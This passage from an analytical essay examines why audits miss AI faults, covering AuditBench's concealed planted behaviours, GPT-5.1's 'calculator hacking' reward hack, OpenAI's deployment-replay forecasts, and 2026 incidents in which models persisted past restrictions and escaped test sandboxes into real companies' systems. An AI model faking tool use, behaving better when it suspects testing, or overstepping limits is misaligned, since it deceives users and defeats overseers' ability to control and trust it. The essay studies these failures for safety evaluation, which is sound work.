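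The same thing happened with evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries for the model that gets peppier described its rising enthusiasm directly, but agents interpreted this as sycophancy and submitted the wrong behaviour. Of the five conditions for catching a fault, the agents had met those of reaching the trace and reading it, but not that of recognising what it was.

### Checking a hypothesis and thinking of one

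The team also tested the tools without the agent. They gave an AI judge a tool's output and a description of the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output would help an inspector who didn't know about the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

AuditBench gives three reasons for this. One is that agents underuse good tools, such as text completion. Another is that some tools mislead agents. One tool pushed the target's activations towards honesty, and the target then often reported faults it didn't have. On the document-trained models with SFT concealment, agents with this tool did 11 points worse than agents with chat alone.

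The remaining reason is that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the hypothesis. The judge is told that the model hard-codes test answers and has to decide only whether a label about competitive programming is relevant, which it clearly is. The agent gets the same label among many others and has to come up with "hard-codes test answers" from everything a model might do wrong.

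People who look back at a failure already know the answer, as the judge did. The judge had instructions to consider what a busy inspector without the answer would conclude from the output, but its verdicts didn't predict how well the agent would do. So finding a trace of a known fault in old records doesn't show that an inspector would have recognised it.

Knowledge of the answers also influenced the tools. The team tried different settings of its SAE filter on models whose behaviours they knew, and kept the setting that produced the most useful evidence. This is a reasonable way to build a tool, but the filter then reflects the kinds of fault its builders had in mind. Its instructions are to reject features about an assistant's communication style, presumably because every chatbot has many of them. The filter could easily reject a feature for gushing praise on those grounds.

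The weak results for tools that read models' internals surprised some researchers. The team had trained the models only against confessing in words, so one might expect internal traces to survive. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on the *AuditBench* post had expected such tools to do much better and called the result a meaningful blow to this use of interpretability. Another agreed in part, but thought the result counted mostly against today's methods, since many others are untried. The second view seems logically right to me, but a company deciding on a release this year can use only today's methods.

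### A fault that nobody planted

The benchmark also had an accidental fault. To check the first set of models, the team had an AI system read 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and look for any odd behaviour other than the planted one. It found that some models didn't stop at the end of their reply but went on to write the user's next message, often reacting to what they had just said.

A search for this behaviour found it in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts, almost all from models with KTO concealment. The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, about 11% of the KTO examples trained the model to produce a user's message. The team corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments. In a test on the worst-affected model, the share of replies with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The team's March 2026 blog post has the older results, including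 about 37% for ordinary chat.

An open-ended search found this fault even though nobody had listed it. The fault was relatively easy to find because it was common and a reader doesn't need a theory of AI safety to see that a chatbot shouldn't answer itself. The search also flagged other possible faults, but when the team sampled about 17,000 further replies, none reappeared in more than 1% of attempts, so they may have been rare accidents.

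The investigator agents had produced all those transcripts while looking for the planted behaviour. Their published instructions were not to count garbled text or formatting artefacts, so an agent that noticed the invented messages would have had good reason to ignore them. The team found the fault when it gave a different reader a broader question about the same conversations.

### Differences from a real release

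The researchers tell the agent that "there IS a specific quirk" and that it should keep searching even after it thinks it has found the quirk. The agent stops when it runs out of time or tokens. The players in Olah's auditing game also knew there was something to find, an advantage that a release inspector doesn't have.

Allowing ten guesses is also generous. If an agent uses all ten and gets one right in each successful run, then even at a 58% success rate only about 1 guess in 17 is correct. The researchers know which guess is correct because they planted the behaviour. Suppose that one release in five has a serious fault that is not on the list (the same invented figure as before), and that the agent does as well on real faults as on planted ones. Over 100 releases it would submit 1,000 guesses, and about 12 would be right. Somebody would have to investigate the other 988, including 800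 about models with no such fault.

Several groups have changed the set-up to remove some of these advantages. The agent in *Distill to Detect* (2026) is told only that the model "may contain" a hidden behaviour, but is still instructed to look for a biased preference. In an earlier contest, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the inspectors faced two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three that didn't. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave auditors five levels of knowledge about models that secretly favour a politician. Fixed sets of prompts detected nothing until the auditor knew which politician the models favoured.

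Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, let an auditor report that a model had no hidden behaviour. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model than AuditBench's agent. The targets were AuditBench's 14 document-trained models with SFT concealment, the easiest kind to audit. The auditor read each target's answers to questions such as what makes the model different from other assistants. When the prompt pressed the target to state its goals, the auditor identified at least the topic of the behaviour from 20 answers in 80% of trials. With 50 answers, it described the behaviour exactly in 62% of trials.

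The same auditor did badly on ordinary Llama, which has no planted behaviour. With that prompt and 50 answers, it correctly reported finding nothing in only 8% of trials. With two less forceful prompts, it did so in about half. When it was wrong, it usually reported that the model wanted to maximise user engagement, because Llama had made up that goal under pressure. An inspector who got such a report about a new chatbot might take it seriously, since a company could easily train that goal into a model by accident.

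Sonnet also tended to identify the topic of a planted behaviour but miss the harm. Prasanna and colleagues trained fresh copies of Llama on the suspect models' answers, which made the copies more likely to disclose the behaviour. When the suspect model withheld information from users who might harm animals, Sonnet typically wrote that the copy advocated animal welfare. A company might reasonably release a model based on that description, without knowing that it withholds information from users.

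A newer tool also raised success rates. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With the add-on, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool. These figures come from the first set of models, so they aren't directly comparable with the 58.0% above. The add-on tends to report behaviours from its training even in models that don't have them. Like Petri's scenarios, its training examples act as a list that can lead an inspector away from the fault.

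Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated scoring system. This training had given the model 52 related habits. The add-on got the model to report 16 of them, but never the aim behind them. An inspector with those 16 reports would know something was wrong but would still have to work out what connected the habits.

It is hard to say whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than real faults. Narrow fine-tuning may make them easier to find, as with the faults that researchers planted to test model diffing. But the team trained its models to deny their behaviours, and GPT-4o had no such training. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained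 models with KTO concealment. On that harder group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Companies train chatbots largely on conversations, so results from the document-trained models may be too optimistic.

Some failures may also occur because the behaviour was planted weakly. The team made smaller versions of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of them. Only seven passed, by showing their behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The main Llama models all showed their behaviours more than ordinary Llama in the team's own tests, but an agent can still miss a behaviour because the model rarely displays it during the inspection.

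## Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 and the replay of real conversations

Researchers planted the faults in AuditBench, so they knew what an inspector ought to find. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November 2025, had a fault that arose by accident. Its Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, sometimes opened its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. The behavior could mislead users, who tend to trust an answer more when they see that the model consulted the web.

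OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick because training rewards it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a model that learned to use search superficially. Training therefore seems to have rewarded the model for using its web tool, regardless of what it used the tool for. Typing a sum into the browser would then get the same reward as a real search, with less effort.

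Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 models that OpenAI studied. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 presented as true something that its own reasoning had marked as untrue. If GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was higher than that, an inspector who read 10,000 of its replies at random could expect to come across more than 30 cases.

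Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, all of whom work at OpenAI, claim in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that the company would have found the fault before release if it had replayed old conversations with the new model. This claim is easier to check than most like it because OpenAI has the old model, the old conversations and a written procedure.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-5.1

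OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the results of the safety checks for the launch, which tested whether the model produced forbidden content in 13 categories, whether known jailbreaks worked on it, and how it handled harmful requests that included images. The addendum reports no test of deception or of honesty about tools. OpenAI had discussed deceptive behaviour in its GPT-5 system card three months earlier, so deception was a known kind of fault, but calculator hacking appears to have been a new form of it.

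OpenAI also used small A/B tests before the launch to estimate how often the new models responded badly to users who showed signs of mental illness, emotional dependence or suicidal thoughts. If the version in those tests already had the calculator habit, OpenAI had real conversations that showed it, but its graders were checking them for something else.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December, compared deception in GPT-5.1 Thinking and the next model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. AI monitors that read the models' reasoning judged GPT-5.1 deceptive in 7.7% of real traffic and GPT-5.2 in 1.6%. The tests that OpenAI had built to provoke deception showed the opposite trend. When researchers asked about an image they had removed and demanded an answer in a strict format, GPT-5.1 made something up 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. On impossible coding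 tasks, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. OpenAI had partial explanations for both results, such as GPT-5.2's greater obedience to instructions like "only output an integer". Still, an inspector with only these two tests would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the less honest model, even though the monitors judged it deceptive less often in real traffic.

In another test, the researchers asked questions that required a web search and made every browser call return an error. The two models did about equally badly, at 9.4% and 9.1%. This test catches a model that invents search results, but it is unlikely to catch one that uses a working browser to add up numbers.

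### Replaying conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation takes its prompts from what users recently asked, so nobody has to imagine a fault in order to write a test for it. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
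3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add whatever the audit finds to the list of known misbehaviours, fix the grading instructions for each item, and use them to forecast how often each misbehaviour will occur after release.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, compare the results with the forecasts, and check whether the list was missing anything.

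The audit in step 3 is open-ended, but it covers only misalignment, not all odd behavior. The forecasts in step 4 are targeted, because GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply against 20 named categories, including hate, lying about tools, and unsafe answers about self-harm. None of the 20 is flattery, though one covers replies that reinforce a user's delusions.

The team argues that replay reduces the problem of coverage to two smaller ones: replaying enough conversations and having an auditor sensitive enough to notice a fault in them. Of the five conditions for catching a fault, replaying more conversations helps with reaching the trace but not with recognising it.

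Replay also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. The team showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 99% of the transcripts from every conventional test. It mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected a test, and replay should give such models less opportunity to do so.

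The sample of ChatGPT traffic leaves out business customers, temporary chats, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and any conversation with an attached file. A fault that appears only when someone uploads a spreadsheet would never occur in the replay, however many conversations OpenAI used. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation. In the team's early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

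### "Would have surfaced"

The order of events matters here, because the claim is about what OpenAI could have known in early November 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2; Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI publish a post on testing models with real conversations |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI publishes its safety card for GPT-5.4, with replay results and calculator hacking on the list of faults |
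| 6 March 2026 | The team registers its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 |
| 20 April 2026 | The team registers revised forecasts |
| 21 April 2026 | The team first looks at how GPT-5.4 behaved in real use |
| 16 June 2026 | OpenAI announces deployment simulation and the claim about calculator hacking |

Williams and colleagues write that their audit "would have surfaced" calculator hacking before release, and they call the detection retrospective. They don't say when they ran the audit, which of them ran it, or whether those people already knew about the fault. At least three members of the team probably knew about it by December. Three core members wrote the December post from which the team takes its misalignment categories, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) credits the company's earlier research with reporting calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

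OpenAI may have discovered the fault through the audit. If so, the discovery was open-ended and didn't depend on hindsight, and its only shortcoming was that it came too late. Or somebody may have noticed the fault in another way, and the team then ran the audit to see whether it would turn up. People who already know about a fault can adjust an auditor's instructions until it finds that fault, sometimes without meaning to. They can also pick the right item out of a long list of suspicious ones. The paper defines all 20 graded categories but doesn't include the audit's instructions, its output for GPT-5.1 or the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell how much the finding depended on people who already knew the answer.

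OpenAI's announcement is less careful than the paper and at one point presents a hypothetical about 2025 as an actual result. It says that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", although elsewhere it uses "would have surfaced". The Decoder, a technology news site, later also described it as an actual result, writing that the simulation "uncovered hidden misbehavior".

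Another experiment supports part of the claim without depending on hindsight. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these conversations at a rate similar to that in real use. The prompts were written at least 18 months before the model came out, so nobody could have chosen them to bring out the fault. The fault also didn't need to appear in the old models' replies.

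This is good evidence for two of the five conditions, that the fault left a trace in the model's behaviour and that ordinary conversations reached it. It is much weaker evidence of recognition, because the grader in this experiment had calculator hacking on its list. WildChat is also a weak guide to this type of fault in general. For the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks, which include calculator hacking, the forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor about 37 times larger than for the others.

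Sheahan and Carroll also tried a judge with no list. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking read replies from 15 models made by four companies, with 10,000 prompts for each model, and say whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that researchers had also scored with Petri, the auditing tool that barely helped AuditBench's agents, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. A judge without a list can therefore measure something consistent. But the comparison used only how often the judge objected, and a judge could rank models well by spotting familiar faults such as made-up facts. It would have been more informative to know whether this judge described calculator hacking in its own words when given GPT-5.1's replies.

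### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

For GPT-5.4, the team did more to rule out hindsight. It registered its forecasts and statistical tests on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers record their plans, before looking at any data on how the model behaved in use. The real conversations dated from 12 to 26 March 2026, and nobody on the team inspected the results until 21 April.

The main analysis, however, replaced the pre-launch forecasts with new ones, which the team registered on 20 April after GPT-5.4 had come out and they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody had seen the results by then, but a company deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 couldn't have used these forecasts. The paper dates the first set to 6 March and places it before the release, but OpenAI's card for the model is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to start seven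 days after release, started on 12 March. Time zones may explain the difference.

The team compared its forecasts with those of two simpler methods. One assumes that each misbehaviour will be exactly as common as it was in the previous model. The other takes a model's failure rate on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and converts it into a forecast for ordinary use. This method is available only for the nine categories of forbidden content that have such prompts.

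To score a forecast rate p for a misbehaviour that then occurs K times in N replies, the team used

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

which is lowest when p equals the observed rate. The formula punishes a forecaster severely for calling something almost impossible when it then happens fairly often. The table shows how the replay did on this score at each stage. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large if neither method were really better.

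| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | Better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the results. One fixed a programming error that had weakened the challenging-prompts method, and another a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the replay, and Williams and colleagues deserve credit for reporting them. They accept that the final comparison with challenging prompts no longer counts as confirming their hypothesis, even though p is below 0.05. The hypothesis that replay would predict better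 than the previous model's rate failed at every stage.

OpenAI emphasises how often each method predicted the direction of change. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). These cases come from three launches, two of which the team studied only afterwards. For GPT-5.4 alone, the replay was right in 4 of 4 cases and challenging prompts in 2 of 4. The entire pooled difference comes from five cases, three about extremism and two about violent crime. In the extremism cases, the challenging prompts produced no failures from either the old or the new model, so they predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. This is a real weakness of a small, fixed test set, but 13 cases are few, and all of them concern forbidden content rather than a new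 kind of fault.

The replay gave a usable estimate for every category without anyone writing a test for each, which the simpler methods can't do. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to include some of the best and worst. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
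| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. A company that saw that forecast before launch would have had good reason to investigate. Encouraging emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common, although the replay had predicted a slight fall.

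### A hypothesis that nothing new would appear

The team's remaining hypothesis, about unanticipated failures, was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The team audited about 700,000 real conversations from after the release and found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold comes from a calculation. The team assumed that its audit would always recognise a new fault that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds of fault to find. It wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. If a fault is expected to occur λ times in a large sample, the probability of seeing fewer than ten cases is

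P(fewer than 10) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

This falls to 0.5% when λ is about 20, and 20 cases in 700,000 is a rate of 0.00286%.

The calculation is sound if the assumption about the auditor holds, but that assumption is the step most in doubt. AuditBench's agents could read a plain description of a model's rising enthusiasm and still report the wrong fault. Suppose GPT-5.4 had a fault that occurred 500 times in the sample, and the auditor took it for ordinary behaviour each time. The audit would report nothing new, and the hypothesis would appear to hold. The same kind of auditor would have missed the fault in the replayed conversations for the same reason, so agreement between the two audits couldn't reveal the problem.

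Even an excellent auditor can't find a new fault in a launch that has none. The outcome is some evidence that GPT-5.4 was free of common new faults, but not that the replay catches such faults. The team's only evidence for that is calculator hacking, which they call limited because it is a single behaviour and was relatively common.

### Calculator hacking, underestimated 21 times

The worst of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given 11.0, which is also too low but much closer. On the team's scoring formula, the replay's error on calculator hacking accounts for most of its net disadvantage against using the previous model's rate, and without that error the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

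The error also affects the claim about GPT-5.1. Suppose that calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, and that OpenAI had replayed 200,000 conversations to look for new faults. The replies would have included about 70 cases at the real rate, but only three or four at the rate the simulation produced. The team assumes its audit works at ten cases, so the audit could easily have missed the fault in March, even though the same method would have caught it in November.

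To find out what went wrong, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated conditions or from chance. These conditions caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With perfect simulated conditions, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since addressed it. This is plausible because the fault involves misusing a browser, and the model can misuse it in the familiar way only if the simulated browser works like the real one. Nobody has yet published a blind forecast from the repaired system showing that the error is gone.

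Tools pose a harder problem when the model can use them to change things. An unreleased model that replays an employee's coding session might delete files or send messages, the kind of harm the inspection is meant to prevent. The team therefore had a second model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services. They then showed another AI system a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The judging system was itself a version of GPT-5.4, and a session can look realistic without producing the right faults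 at the right rate. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 and used it again for GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. It expected the real figure to be lower, because ChatGPT has other safeguards besides the model's own training. It later measured 63 per 100,000. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, but few other claims about a model's safety give outsiders a number to compare with the outcome.

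### How many replies an inspector needs

If a fault occurs in a share p of replies, the probability that it occurs at least once in n randomly chosen replies is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, n is about 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation to describe what their WildChat sample could detect.

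This is the number needed for the sample to contain the fault at least once. If the inspector recognises only a share s of the cases, n rises to about 3 / (p × s). A single odd reply is easy to dismiss, so an inspector may need to see several before noticing a pattern. For a 95% chance of recognising at least ten cases, the 3 in the formula becomes 15.7. The table gives the results for a fault with a rate of 0.003%.

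| Share of cases the auditor recognises | Replies needed to recognise one | Replies needed to recognise ten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 520,000 |
| Half | 200,000 | 1 million |
| One in ten | 1 million | 5.2 million |

These numbers are affordable for a company like OpenAI, which can replay more conversations by paying for more computation. But finding rarer faults this way soon becomes impractical. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Replaying one million conversations gives about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require replaying about 30 million. They suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for the bias. However, inspectors need some idea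 of what the trouble will be to choose those conversations.

The arithmetic also assumes that an auditor misses half the cases of every fault at random, but an auditor may recognise nearly all cases of one fault and none of another. If it mistakes a fault for normal behaviour, s is zero and no number of replies is enough to detect it.

False alarms grow with the sample too. If the auditor wrongly flagged one sound reply in a thousand, a rate I made up for illustration, it would raise about 200 false alarms in 200,000 replies. A fault as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.1 would add more than 600 correct flags, which would be hard to overlook, while a fault at 0.003% would add six. Grouping similar flags helps, because six descriptions of the same odd behaviour stand out more than six unrelated complaints. Whether it helps enough depends on the actual number of false alarms, which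 Williams and colleagues don't give.

### What users' reactions add

A model's users sometimes notice faults that an auditor would not. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) looked for faults through users' reactions. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood had worsened. They considered, without a list of faults to check, whether anything ChatGPT did might have caused the change. AI systems then grouped the judges' findings to show which problems recurred.

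One user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in their area. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous and the code would have looked reasonable to most inspectors. Only the user's dismay at losing their data showed that ChatGPT had misread the request. A third user asked ChatGPT to stop offering further help after eight replies in a row ended with the same offer, though any one of those replies would have passed an inspection.

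Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mood is therefore useful for narrowing the search, but violations are uncommon even in the soured conversations. If 5% of ordinary conversations contained a violation (an invented figure), 10% of the soured ones would, and the judges would still have to sort them from the other 90%. Sheahan also compared the judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with what people had already said about those models. The judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, for example, which many users had complained about. This is a reasonable check on the method, but it shows the judges finding differences that were already known.

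As judges, newer models found more of the real problems in a test set rated by experts. GPT-5 found more than o3, and o3 found more than o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. Sheahan concludes that even o1 wasn't capable enough for this type of audit. Whether AI judges would have caught a fault in an older model therefore depends partly on which judges existed at the time.

A replay can't show how users would react to a new model, because it ends with the model's reply. The old transcript contains the user's next message, but that message responds to what the old model wrote. Another AI system could play the user, but it would be guessing how a person might feel from how people reacted to earlier models. It couldn't discover, as a real user might, that a macro had wiped out a day's work. An A/B test or an alpha phase can supply real reactions before a full launch, but it exposes some users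 to the fault.

Users' mood would also have been a poor way to find calculator hacking. The user gets a correct sum and a false impression that the model searched the web, and has no reason to be upset. The judges sometimes found faults that users hadn't noticed, but only in conversations that had soured for some reason. GPT-4o's flattery would have been even harder to find this way, since users in OpenAI's A/B test rated the flattering model higher and came back more often.

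## Agent failures of 2026 that existing tests did not cover

Replaying a ChatGPT conversation produces one new reply, which is too little to inspect a model that works alone for hours. In 2026, OpenAI gave its staff limited, monitored access to such a model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, reports that the model misbehaved in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited access.

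### Failures that take an hour

The failures came from persistence. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's rules and worked for an hour to get past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up on the submission. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Many controls on AI assistants miss such sequences because they check one action at a time.

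A half-hour test can't record a failure that takes an hour, however many times the inspector repeats it. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which a short test wouldn't reveal.

Some invented numbers show how much persistence matters. Suppose each attempt to get round a restriction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

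1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 0.3% for a model that gives up after three attempts and 63% for one that makes a thousand. Inspectors who had tested only the first kind of model would have had little reason to worry about the restriction.

OpenAI called the failures novel. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that none of them was really unexpected, because a system that pursues its task against its user's instructions is "the most classic alignment failure of all". Both descriptions seem fair, because people had foreseen the general fault decades before this model existed, but OpenAI's tests didn't cover the form it took.

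OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be minor. Because the test covered only known failures, it gives little evidence of whether the safeguards would catch an unanticipated one.

### The transcripts Anthropic went back to

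On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that disclosure prompted the company to search the transcripts of its own security tests for any cases where Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed.

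The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and in a few runs it got into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had been available for about three months. Anthropic hadn't noticed the incidents at the time. Neither had Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, or the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

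Even this search was incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of them. In a follow-up on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it came across the missing set in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had read that record for about seven months, and Anthropic had released the finished model in the meantime.

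Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was large but targeted, so the first scan would have filtered out any fault that left no sign of internet access.

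The transcripts also didn't settle what was wrong with the models. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept writing that its targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Analysis of the models' internals found only weak evidence that their statements differed from their internal state.

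An automated inspector could have made the same mistake. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts. The monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5's reasoning led them, too, to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, though its earlier safety reports had described milder forms of the same biased reasoning and recklessness. Its testing had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

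### Google, OpenAI and the same contractor

Irregular also tested models for other companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, in which Gemini had got into three companies' systems during an Irregular exercise in May. The Wall Street Journal had broken the story. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case from the same test environment and a separate case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The table shows how long each record went unnoticed.

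| Developer and tester | When it happened | When someone noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Irregular | January | August | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search |
| Google, with Irregular | May | Google heard in late July | Irregular notified Google |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not stated | OpenAI heard on 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI |
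| OpenAI and Anthropic, with the AI Security Institute | From 25 July | 28 July | Monitoring detected unusual data transfers |

Google's case involved a delay similar to Anthropic's, with about two months between the event and its discovery. But from what Google and Irregular have said, Google learned of it from the contractor, not from rereading its own records. Google publicly confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no need to disclose them because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. That may be a reasonable view of the harm, but disclosure also gives other companies a reason to search their own records. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public.

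The AI Security Institute noticed its case within three days of starting the tests and contained it about an hour after the alarm. An alarm for unusual data transfers doesn't require anyone to predict what a model might do or why. However, it detects only faults that involve moving data, so it would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

### Why the records went unread

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

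Random samples are a poor way to find six runs among 141,006. If the inspector reads a share s of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six is
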